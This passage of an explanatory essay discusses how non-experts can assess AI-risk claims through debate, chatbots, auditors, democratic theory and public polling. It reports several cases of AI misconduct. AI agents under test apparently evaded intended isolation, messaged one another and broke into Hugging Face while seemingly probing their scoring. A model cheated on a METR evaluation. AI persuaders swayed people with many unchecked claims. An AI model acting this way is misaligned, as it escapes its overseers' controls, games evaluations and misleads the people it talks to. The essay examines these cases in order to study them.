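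People also judge debates carelessly. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges who got the answer wrong had often missed a clear argument from the honest side, followed a false intuition, or stopped the debate too early. Readers of public arguments about AI can try to avoid these mistakes.

A harder problem arises when Bob knows that Alice's argument is wrong but can't say where. A computer can quickly establish that a very large number is not prime without finding what divides it. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime, and supports this with a thousand smaller claims, each ruling out divisors within a certain range. Both debaters know that one of the smaller claims is false, but finding it could take longer than anyone has. If Bob guesses, he will probably pick a true claim and lose.

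In this case the judge could run the quick test herself, but many questions have no such test. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes different debate rules to reduce the problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) describes how a company might use debate to argue that an AI system won't sabotage the company's research, but lists open problems that someone would have to solve to make the argument convincing.

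This limits the usefulness of a book that sets out every step of the case for danger, which one person in Lemien's thread wanted. An expert who rejects a long argument but can't name the faulty step might be evasive or might be in Bob's position. Both warnings and safety cases can be long enough for this to happen.

### Asking a chatbot

Many people who want to know whether AI is dangerous will ask a chatbot. This is more like listening to Carro and colleagues' single adviser than to a debate, and chatbots are also very persuasive.

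In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change strangers' minds about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours. On a 100-point scale of agreement, they moved people 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved people another 4.6 points. In a separate experiment, AI and professional fundraisers both increased people's donations to a charity compared with an unrelated chat, but the increase from AI was more than three times as large.

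AI seems to have won mainly by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to short messages at human speed, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

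Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. The systems had also been instructed to persuade, which ordinary chatbots usually aren't. The results suggest that people wouldn't notice if chatbots misled them about AI risk, but they don't show that chatbots do so.

Experience with an adviser may not help much, because someone who asks whether AI will escape human control does not learn the correct answer afterwards. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions about subjects such as physics and probability with an AI adviser that was always right, always wrong or somewhere in between. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable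 one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable adviser 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, so they had not learned which kind of adviser they had.

It therefore makes sense to find the two or three facts on which a chatbot's conclusion depends, and to ignore how many it offers in total. The reader can check those facts elsewhere and ask a separate chatbot to argue against them. This makes the exchange more like a debate, though both chatbots may have learned the same mistakes. The company behind a chatbot also has an interest in what people believe about AI.

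### When something has already happened

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that agents had been exchanging messages even though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that hundreds of them had taken part in the attack. METR thought the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scoring them.

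A lay reader can draw some conclusions from this without mathematics. One break-in would disprove any claim that the barriers around such tests were secure, just as one mismatch shows that a matrix product is wrong. The incident also shows that large numbers of AI agents can work together in ways their developer didn't intend. By the formula above, a reader should think the next argument that depends on similar barriers is more likely to have a flaw.

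The incident doesn't show how often such incidents happen, because that would require knowing how many comparable tests ended without trouble. It also provides little evidence about whether AI systems have lasting aims of their own. OpenAI had given these agents hacking tasks, and they may simply have continued them where they had no permission to be.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons for caution about attributing motives to AI systems. It reviews research on whether these systems "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers didn't intend. It compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers relied too much on anecdotes, read human traits into animals and lacked a strong theory. In one project, a chimpanzee called Nim seemed to produce sentences in sign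 language, but the project's researchers later studied the recordings and found that he was largely copying his teachers.

The Hugging Face attack came a year after that criticism and is better evidence than a striking remark in a laboratory test, because it affected a real company. Readers can avoid reading too much into it by describing the events without words such as "wanted" or "conspired": programs left messages where other programs could read them, and hundreds of programs took part in breaking into another company's computers. That would alarm anyone responsible for computer security, but it doesn't settle what more capable systems would do if nobody had asked them to hack.

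### Outside auditors

Most people will never examine an AI company's records, so they need someone else to do it. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, though developers had to start registering in November 2026.

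In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to admitting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement with President Trump that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The agreement is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

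An auditor's approval is stronger evidence if the company couldn't choose what the auditor saw or remove data from the published report. Anthropic removed data from the published report in the case of METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. A reader can also ask what result would have led the auditor to object. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team assess a risk as objectively as it can while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that each then criticise the other's work. An audit that includes a team trying to show that the danger is real is harder to pass than one that only confirms that the company followed its own procedures.

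Johnson preferred a court for the collider case because a court can order people to testify and hand over documents. An auditor working under a voluntary agreement has no such power. If a company refuses to show its records, the auditor can only resign or tell the public.

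## Whether a say in decisions requires technical knowledge

The forum commenter who couldn't tell which AI experts to believe can still vote for a politician who promises to regulate AI or one who promises not to. Some people think this is a weakness of democracy. Whether they are right depends on what entitles a person to share in a decision, which may differ from what entitles them to believe something.

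### Believing, judging and deciding

In 1993 the philosopher Tyler Burge defended the Acceptance Principle, which holds that people are entitled to accept what others present to them as true, as long as they understand it and have no stronger reason not to. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, gives the example of a stranger who says she grew up in Spokane. You have no evidence about whether she is trustworthy. Burge thinks you are entitled to believe her, while philosophers who follow David Hume think you need some positive evidence first.

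Burge also tried to derive the principle from the nature of reason. Graham grants the principle but thinks this derivation fails, so the principle may hold only because people usually tell the truth. Either way, it covers fewer AI safety claims than everyday ones. The stranger gains nothing by lying about Spokane, but a company gains a lot if people believe its model is safe. If independent experts also dispute the claim, listeners have strong reasons not to believe the company.

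An opinion of one's own is one a person has reached by weighing the reasons for and against it. Everyone is free to have opinions, but being entitled to one here means having weighed enough of the reasons to make it sensible. Sharing in a decision, by contrast, means having some influence over the result, such as a vote or a right to be heard.

A person can have one of these entitlements without the others. A child whose doctor says that an injection will sting is entitled to believe it, but has no informed opinion about the treatment and doesn't decide whether to have it. An engineer in Berlin who has spent months studying a Californian AI bill may have a well-informed opinion about it but no vote in California, while a Californian who has never heard of the bill can vote. A juror has to help decide whether a defendant is guilty, but isn't entitled simply to take the prosecutor's word for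 it.

### The case for leaving AI decisions to specialists

Someone who thinks non-specialists should stay out of decisions about AI could argue as follows:

1. Decisions about AI turn on technical facts.
2. Only specialists can assess those facts.
3. Whoever cannot assess the facts should not share in the decision.
4. Therefore only specialists should make decisions about AI.

One objection to leaving decisions to specialists is that they may be selfish or have poor moral judgement. The political scientist Robert Dahl examined guardianship, a form of rule by experts that tries to meet this objection, in his 1985 book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* and in a lecture based on it. *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985) describes guardianship as rule by a small elite whose members know which results are good, know how to bring them about, and can be relied on to put the public good before their own.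 Plato proposed such a system, and Lenin claimed something similar for his party. Dahl points out that the many brutal regimes that have claimed to be guardians don't refute the idea, since democracy would also look bad if people judged it by its worst examples.

Robert Dahl chose nuclear weapons as his example because he thought they made the best case for guardianship, or rule by experts. Few public questions were as complex, and none had such enormous consequences for so many people. Many people would now say the same of AI.

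The philosopher Jason Brennan adds a moral reason to care about competence. Voters who choose a bad government impose it on everyone else, whereas someone who hires a bad plumber damages their own home. In his book *Against Democracy*, Brennan compares voters to a jury. A defendant has a right not to be convicted by jurors who ignored the evidence, and he thinks citizens have a similar right to competent government. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Values-Only Voting?* (2017), he argues that most voters are badly informed and support politicians they would reject if they knew more. If he is right, a badly informed vote wrongs people whether it permits an AI system that endangers them or bans one that would have helped them.

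### How much evidence of safety is enough

Suppose testers try 3,000 times to get a new model to help them make a weapon, and it refuses every time. If the model would help once in every 1,000 attempts on average, there is about a 5% chance of seeing 3,000 refusals in a row. The chance of seeing only refusals would be 37% with 1,000 attempts and 1% with about 4,600. Statisticians can calculate these figures, but statistics can't determine how many refusals to require before the company releases the model, or whether one failure in a thousand would be acceptable.

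This is an example of inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. He would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

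Now suppose Ana and Ben both accept, after all the tests, that there is a 2% chance the model is dangerous. Ana thinks releasing a dangerous model would be nine times as bad as holding back a safe one, while Ben thinks it would be 99 times as bad. If holding back a safe model counts as a loss of 1, they can compare the expected losses from releasing the model and from holding it back.

| | Ana | Ben |
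|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from releasing the model | 0.02 × 9 = 0.18 | 0.02 × 99 = 1.98 |
| Expected loss from holding it back | 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 | 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 |
| Better choice | release | hold back |
| Highest acceptable chance of danger | 10% | 1% |

Ana and Ben agree about every technical fact and still reach opposite conclusions. A better knowledge of machine learning wouldn't settle their disagreement.

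Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists risk error even while choosing their methods and interpreting their data, before they have a result to report. She is answering the view that scientists should report the 2% and leave the rest to politicians. The philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin both defended a division of this kind. Her main example is research on whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals get cancer even without the chemical, so researchers have to decide how large a difference between the exposed and unexposed animals counts as real. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both errors.

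People who test AI make similar choices. METR had to decide whether to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as failure, and the decision changed the model's time horizon more than twentyfold. Politicians who saw only the final figure wouldn't know that METR had made a choice.

Values still can't replace evidence. Douglas agrees with the philosopher Carl Hempel that a value judgement can't make a hypothesis more or less likely to be true. Ana's wish for new medicines, for example, is not evidence that the model is safe. Decisions about AI depend on technical facts, as those who argue for specialists assume, but they also depend on how bad various mistakes would be.

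Specialists could make those judgements too, but Dahl saw no reason to think that the people who planned for nuclear war were especially good at moral questions, and he suspected that their work might even have dulled their moral sense. He imagined a choice between two strategies. One is more likely to prevent a nuclear war, but if it fails, almost every American dies. The other is less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. If the chance of war is 10% under the first strategy and 40% under the second, the expected number of deaths is about the same. Some people would accept a higher risk of war to be sure that the country survived, and others wouldn't. Dahl thought there could be no expert answer to the question of which strategy to choose.

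### Whether only specialists can assess the facts

Non-specialists can assess some technical facts indirectly. Christiano (2019) argues in *Democracy, Participation, and Information* that people rely on doctors and mechanics all the time, and usually get what they want without being able to explain how the treatment or repair worked. He says critics of democracy overlook this when they cite surveys in which 30% to 60% of people get basic political questions wrong. These critics assume that people can act well only on reasons they understand for themselves.

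Christiano also points out that groups who win the vote tend to do better afterwards. After Black people and poor white people in the American South lost the vote in the late nineteenth century, they lost a great deal of public spending on schools and other services. They regained much of it soon after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. This is good evidence that people with little education can use a vote to advance their interests. However, parents can see whether their children's school is getting better, while nobody can see in the same way whether a policy is making a loss of control over AI less likely.

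Indirect assessment is also much less useful when the experts disagree. Watson (2025) argues in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that when experts in the same field disagree about a new question, their opinions cancel out for the time being, and non-experts should suspend judgement. Asking another group of non-experts to break the tie would make no sense. That seems right, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to leave decisions about AI to specialists. A government would get very different advice about extinction depending on whether it appointed Hinton or LeCun, and a non-specialist would have to make that choice.

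It is also unclear who counts as a specialist. Whether society could cope with a very capable AI system depends on courts, armies and banks as well as on neural networks, and nobody is an expert on all of them. Dahl thought that specialised training makes people ignorant of other subjects, and that technical judgements often rest on untested assumptions about how the world works. In the 1970s, for example, the United States fitted many of its missiles with several independently targeted warheads. Critics used common sense to predict that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. By the mid-1980s the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to single-warhead missiles.

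Dahl also mentions the locked briefcase containing the codes a president needs to order a nuclear attack. An official who had been responsible for it wrote that no president he served could open it. Only certain aides knew the combination, and if the man carrying it had died on the way, somebody would have had to blow it open.

These stories show that experts can miss things an outsider would notice, but not how often this happens, because people are much less likely to retell cases in which common sense was wrong. Even so, a government that consulted only machine-learning researchers would leave out people who knew important facts.

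### The people who bear the risk

Suppose a company wants to store explosives next to a village. The villagers can't calculate the chance of an explosion, but that would be a strange reason not to ask them. They may know something useful, such as that children play by the fence. Even if they don't, they have a claim to be heard because they are the ones who might die.

Dahl quotes John Stuart Mill's view that people's interests are secure only when they are able and willing to defend them. French nuclear testing in Polynesia shows what can happen when they aren't. According to The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, secrecy helped make possible the radioactive poisoning of thousands of civilians. The article also argues that starting a nuclear war is probably the most consequential decision a state can make, so people who believe in democracy can't make it the one decision on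 which the public has no say. The same argument would apply to building a superintelligence, if that is as dangerous as some researchers believe.

A right to be heard is weaker than a vote, so a government might listen to everybody but give extra votes to people who understand AI. Somebody would then have to decide who those people are. Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, argues that any standard of competence will be partisan and disputed, so the people who get less power will have good reason to think that others care less about their interests. A test for AI voters would have this problem. For example, most of the machine-learning researchers in Field's survey would fail a test that safety researchers wrote about instrumental convergence.

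Critics find this too generous to ordinary voters. In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko (2024) replies to Dahl that governing requires virtues and skills that some people will inevitably have more of than others, and questions whether universal suffrage is morally justified. The argument about the villagers also doesn't answer Brennan's point, because the villagers aren't the only people affected. If they wrongly block the store, a quarry may close and its workers may lose their jobs. Similarly, if voters wrongly block an AI system that would have found a cure for a disease, people will die of that disease, many of them in countries where nobody had a vote on the matter.

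Dahl has two replies to the worry about serious mistakes: undemocratic leaders made the worst blunders of the twentieth century, and people learn by making mistakes. The second reply is weak when the mistake is irreversible, since nobody, guardians included, could learn from human extinction. Irreversible dangers therefore support guardianship only if guardians are less likely to make the mistake.

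His distinction between delegating power and giving it away is more helpful. Voters who let an agency set the rules for testing AI can later change its powers or abolish it. People ruled by guardians can take their power back only through revolution. A lack of technical knowledge is a good reason for voters to delegate many decisions, but not to give up control over the people who make them. If AI companies might build something that nobody can switch off, voters have a further reason to keep that control, because they couldn't reclaim it afterwards.

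### Citizens choose the aims and experts choose the means

Thomas Christiano accepts that citizens can't know enough social science to choose good policies. To let them delegate without giving up control, he proposes that they choose society's aims and that legislators, with the help of experts, work out how to achieve them. In *Values-Only Voting?*, Brennan compares this to a yacht owner who chooses the destination and leaves the sailing to the captain. For AI, citizens might decide how much danger to accept in exchange for faster medical progress, and experts would design tests to keep the danger below that limit.

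Brennan then argues that the comparison fails. The yacht's owner can at least tell whether they have arrived in Bermuda or Haiti. But if voters elect a party whose only aim is to reduce unemployment, and unemployment has doubled four years later, the party may have failed or it may have prevented something worse. To find out, voters would need the knowledge of economics that Christiano says they lack. AI policy would be even harder to judge, because ten years without a catastrophe could mean that the safety rules worked or that the danger was never real.

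He also doubts that citizens can choose aims without technical knowledge, because the aims compete with each other. Whether somebody should prefer caution to speed depends on how much a year's delay would improve safety and how many cures it would postpone.

Experts could deal with part of this problem by describing several possible policies, with estimates of what each would cost and achieve, and letting citizens choose. Panels of ordinary people who question experts before making recommendations work roughly like this. But the people who write the options would have a good deal of power. Dahl describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the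 first programme. When the same options are described in terms of deaths, so that either 400 people will die for certain or there is a one-in-three chance that nobody will, most choose the second. Sophisticated respondents changed their minds as often as naive ones, so giving the choice to experts wouldn't remove the effect of wording.

Christiano's division of labour therefore works best when people with opposing views describe the options and citizens can ask questions about them. The division can't be strict, because citizens need some facts to choose sensible aims, but they don't need to work those facts out themselves. Someone can decide whether a year's delay is worth it after hearing what several experts expect it to achieve, even if they can't check the experts' calculations.

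### Accepting the facts but not the advice

In *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, Bennett (2022) distinguishes two kinds of trust in experts. Epistemic trust is believing something because an expert says it is true. Recommendation trust is believing that you should do something because an expert says you should.

His example is a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer. Her doctor explains the possible treatments, and she believes the explanation without checking it. The doctor then recommends surgery, radiotherapy and chemotherapy. The chemotherapy would make her feel very ill for months, and she has recently divorced and gone back to work. If she thinks the doctor has considered only how to reduce her medical risks, she can sensibly reject the advice while believing everything the doctor said about cancer.

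Bennett thinks a patient can trust a doctor's recommendation if she has good reason to believe that the doctor understands her values and has based the advice on them, even if the doctor doesn't share them. This requires more than expertise and honesty, so Anderson's criteria for trusting scientists don't fully apply to recommendations. Evidence that an expert is dishonest or ignores objections is still a good reason to reject their advice, but a degree in epidemiology doesn't show that someone understands what matters to a dying patient. A consensus can even make people more suspicious if they think the experts agree because they all come from the same social class.

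People who hear recommendations about AI are often in the patient's position. A nurse might believe a company's test results and still reject its advice to allow a model's release, because she suspects the company cares more than she does about beating its competitors. Someone with an incurable disease might believe a safety researcher's estimate of the danger and still reject a call for a ten-year halt, because the researcher seems to have given no thought to people who can't wait that long.

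### Public support as a condition

Policy on a technical subject should follow the best available science, but in a democracy it also needs broad public acceptance. Anderson thinks the two are compatible, because ordinary people can recognise which scientists to trust. The philosopher Robin McKenna doubts that it is so easy, because some ways of getting people to accept a policy would be undemocratic. Many people object, for example, that campaigns marketing climate science to particular audiences interfere with people's ability to think for themselves. McKenna is less sure, because a careful campaign might help people think about the science. But if a government won support for its AI policy by having persuasive chatbots talk to millions of voters, it would be hard to tell whether the voters had thought about the policy or just given in.

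The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon among the signatories. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. In its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute complains that companies are pursuing dangerous technology without broad public consent.

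Under guardianship, a scientific consensus would be enough to end the ban. The statement also requires public support, so the public could keep the ban even if every scientist thought superintelligence was safe, but it couldn't end the ban without the scientists' agreement. Non-specialists could therefore veto ending the ban without having to judge the technical case, which is attractive for people who bear a risk they can't assess.

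Critics doubt that anyone could put the statement into practice. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi reports that Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, called it counterproductive. Ball argued that enforcing a ban would need some kind of global coordination, and that an organisation able to enforce it would have almost unchecked power. He also didn't see how existing research could continue if developers had to prove safety first. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with him and described the statement as a call to stop AI.

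Scott Alexander replied that people can usefully declare what they want before anyone has a detailed plan. Max Tegmark pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to enforce. He seems right, and a factory that breaks the rules doesn't endanger the whole world. Ball's worry about unchecked power is also close to Dahl's objection to guardians. The public's veto might have little effect unless an institution could enforce it everywhere, and voters would need a way to control that institution.

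One reader of thezvi's post objected to the requirement for public support, asking whether any technology from fire to mobile phones had ever met such conditions. Probably very few had, and such a rule would have delayed many useful inventions. But people who distrusted the first mobile phones could choose not to buy one, while nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that escaped control. The objection is stronger against applying the rule to ordinary AI products, which the statement doesn't propose.

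It is harder to tell whether the public supports something. The signatories don't say whether they mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, or whether people in every country would have to agree. The institute's polling found that 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo, but opinions can change quickly, and companies can try to change them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the statement, recalls hearing people at OpenAI say that they needed to "sell the public on AGI", meaning AI about as capable as people, because otherwise the public would be angry and wouldn't let them build it. If a company won people over that way, polls would show strong public support but wouldn't show whether people understood the risk they had agreed to.

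## Whether people feel entitled and able to influence AI decisions

People can have a right to influence AI decisions without feeling entitled to do so. A retired bus driver has the same vote as a software engineer, so she has as much right to influence laws on AI. But if a pollster asks her what the government should do about AI, she may answer "don't know" because she thinks the question is for other people. Some people feel entitled without having the right, such as an investor who tells a foreign parliament how to regulate AI.

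### Why people answer "don't know"

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu wrote about this feeling in *Distinction* (1979). He wanted to find out who answers "don't know" to polls, a group newspapers usually ignore. In French surveys, women gave no answer more often than men, and people with little schooling did so more often than people with a lot. The gaps were smaller for everyday matters such as bringing up children and larger for subjects such as foreign policy.

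Bourdieu thought that these people's lack of knowledge was only part of the explanation. He distinguished technical competence, or knowing enough to answer, from social competence, or being seen by oneself and others as someone whose business the question is. He argued that people become technically competent largely because they feel socially competent. A woman who grows up hearing that politics is for educated men has little reason to study it. She may then answer "don't know" without embarrassment because she doesn't think the question is hers to answer.

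If Bourdieu is right, explaining AI clearly won't be enough to get some people to take part. They could understand every word of a leaflet and still think the decision belongs to scientists. But his evidence is differences between groups, which could have other causes. Someone who has closely followed the dispute between Hinton and LeCun might also honestly answer "don't know". People also differ in how willing they are to guess. In 2004 Jeffery Mondak and Mary Anderson reported that about half of the gap between American men and women on political knowledge tests arose because men were more willing to guess, not because they knew more.

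### Internal and external efficacy

Political scientists measure a related feeling called political efficacy. One part of it, internal efficacy, is a person's belief that they are competent to understand and take part in public affairs. Surveys measure it by asking whether people agree with statements such as "I consider myself well-qualified to participate in politics". Agreeing that politics is sometimes too complicated for "a person like me" to understand counts as a sign of low internal efficacy.

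External efficacy is a person's belief that institutions will respond to their participation. People show they lack it by agreeing that "people like me don't have any say about what the government does", or that public officials don't care much what people like them think.

An engineer may understand an AI bill perfectly but be sure that the committee has already made up its mind. Teaching him more about the bill wouldn't change that, but he might reconsider if the committee published the comments it received and showed which ones had led it to alter the text. His neighbour may trust her representative to answer a letter but find the bill baffling. A plain explanation and some practice at asking questions would help her more than seeing the published comments. Jargon probably makes her problem worse, since it leaves readers feeling less knowledgeable even when the writer defines the terms.

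Neither remedy fully helps the person Bourdieu described, who may feel able to follow the subject and expect a polite answer but still think it isn't her place to ask. She may need someone to ask her directly, as a court does when it summons a juror.

### What people tell pollsters about AI

Americans expressed strong opinions on AI safety in polls in the autumn of 2026. AI agents had recently broken into Hugging Face and the heads of AI companies had called for a slower pace, so some of the concern may fade as these events leave the news.

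Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Most respondents (55%) thought slowing down AI development would be a good thing, while 13% thought it would be a bad thing. When asked which was more important, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

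Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. 30% wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports on a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted between 16 and 18 September. Most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

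In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

Some of these results depend heavily on wording. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, also from October, asked people to rate several possible risks. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, less than half the share who told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about human survival. Both results can be right, because people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely.

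The number of "don't know" answers also depends on the pollster. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* gives February 2026 results for a question much like the Associated Press one, and 16% of respondents answered "not sure". In the Associated Press poll, the three substantive answers add up to 99%, leaving almost nobody undecided. Yet the share who thought AI was moving too fast was nearly the same, at 63% and 64%. The months between the polls may explain some of the difference, but it looks as though people without a firm view say "about right" when a poll doesn't let them say they are unsure.

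People outside the United States also worry about losing control of AI. Between 3 and 6 November 2026, the polling group Russian Field asked 1,800 Russian adults online whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* ("Most Russians called the threat of losing control of AI real") reports that 59% thought the fears were definitely or probably justified, 31% thought they were exaggerated, and 10% found the question hard to answer. Older Russians were more worried than younger ones (68% of those over 60, against 49% of those under 30). In the ABC poll, younger Americans were more negative than older ones, but that question was about whether AI is good or bad for society.

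### How much control people think they have

Most American adults think they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, in which 13% thought they had a great deal or quite a bit of control, 30% some, and 57% not too much or none. About six in ten said they would like more.

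This question doesn't measure external efficacy. One person might feel unable to avoid AI at work but be confident that Congress would listen to her. Another might keep AI off his phone without expecting any influence over what companies build. The polls also mostly asked different people at different times, so they don't show that the same individuals hold strong views and feel powerless.

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes a Pew survey of 5,410 adults in August 2024. About 60% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far, and 59% said they had little or no control over AI in their lives. Since these figures add up to about 119%, at least about 19% of adults must have been in both groups, and the share could be as high as 59%.

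Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, seems to belong in both groups. He told the Associated Press that he worried most about people losing their jobs, including himself, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He mentioned the film *Terminator* and said he didn't know where AI would end up. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. "It's going to evolve."

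Theusch has opinions about AI, but his remarks suggest three reasons why a person might feel unable to act on them. He doesn't know how the technology will turn out, he sees nothing he could do, and he expects it to develop regardless of what anyone wants.

### Whether more knowledge would help

Theusch's main problem doesn't seem to be a lack of knowledge. His fear for his job is closer to the view of AI experts than to that of the public. McClain and colleagues found that 62% of AI experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers over the next 20 years, compared with 33% of the public.

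In the same research, Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 people living in the United States who had written papers for or spoken at AI conferences. Of these experts, 46% felt they had little or no control over AI in their own lives, compared with 59% of the public. If a lack of technical knowledge were the main reason people felt this way, one would expect a much bigger gap. Even the 13-point difference may have other causes, since people who work on AI also like it more and probably choose their own tools more often. The experts who replied may also not be typical.

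Pew's 2025 survey allows another check, because it compared groups that differ in how much they have heard about AI.

| Group | Heard a lot about AI | Feel little or no control | Want more control | Not sure if they want more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduate degree | about 60% | 62% | 69% | 16% |
| High school or less | 38% | 54% | 51% | 31% |
| Men | 53% | 57% | 62% | 19% |
| Women | 41% | 57% | 60% | 24% |
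| Under 30 | 62% | 42% | 59% | 12% |
| 65 or older | 32% | 74% | 59% | 32% |

People who have heard more about AI do not consistently feel more in control. Young adults have heard more than older adults and feel less powerless, but men have heard more than women and feel just as powerless. People with postgraduate degrees have heard far more than those who stopped at high school but feel slightly more powerless, possibly because they encounter AI more often. Pew Research Center reports that 46% of them interact with it at least several times a day, compared with 20% of people with a high school education or less. Among all adults, the share who had heard a lot about AI rose by seven points in a year, while the share who felt little or no control hardly moved from 59% in 2024.

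These comparisons are only correlations. Pew's tables divide people by one characteristic at a time, so differences between education levels could partly reflect differences in age or race. People can also hear a lot about AI without understanding it, and the survey didn't test anyone's mathematics.

The last column of the table fits Bourdieu's account better. People with a high school education or less were about twice as likely as postgraduates to be unsure whether they wanted more control. People can answer that question without knowing how a neural network works, though it helps to have some idea of where companies use AI. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% of the less educated and 82% of the postgraduates wanted more control, so most of the 18-point gap between the two groups comes from people who didn't take a position. Women were unsure more often than men, but only by five points,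 and people over 65 were unsure as often as the least educated. Bourdieu might say that these people thought the matter was somebody else's business, but they may equally well have been thinking about it for the first time.

### Distrust

Many Americans doubt that the people who make decisions about AI will consider their interests. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In an earlier Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, only 5% thought that organisations that represent people's interests were leading the development of AI, and 47% thought they were not, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

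CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* describes a May 2026 survey of 2,064 adults. Two-thirds thought that government policy would certainly or probably not ensure that people use AI appropriately, including majorities at every level of education. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* cites a Pew report from June in which 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. About four in ten people told the Associated Press that they trusted neither party on AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained that politicians of both parties were "all just sitting there".

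Distrust therefore looks like a better explanation than ignorance, since it is common among the educated and the uneducated alike. McClain and colleagues found that 53% of AI experts doubted that the government would regulate AI effectively, compared with 62% of the public. But distrust and a feeling of having little control can both be common without one causing the other. Pollsters would at least have to show that people who distrust the government feel less control than those who trust it, and the published results don't include that comparison. Even that finding wouldn't rule out that feeling ignored makes people distrustful.

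Trust also differs from external efficacy, the belief that a government will listen to people like oneself. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a KPMG study of 17 countries in which 86% of people in China were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain. Chinese respondents may have been careful about what they told a pollster, and even those who sincerely believe their government will control AI companies may not believe it will listen to them.

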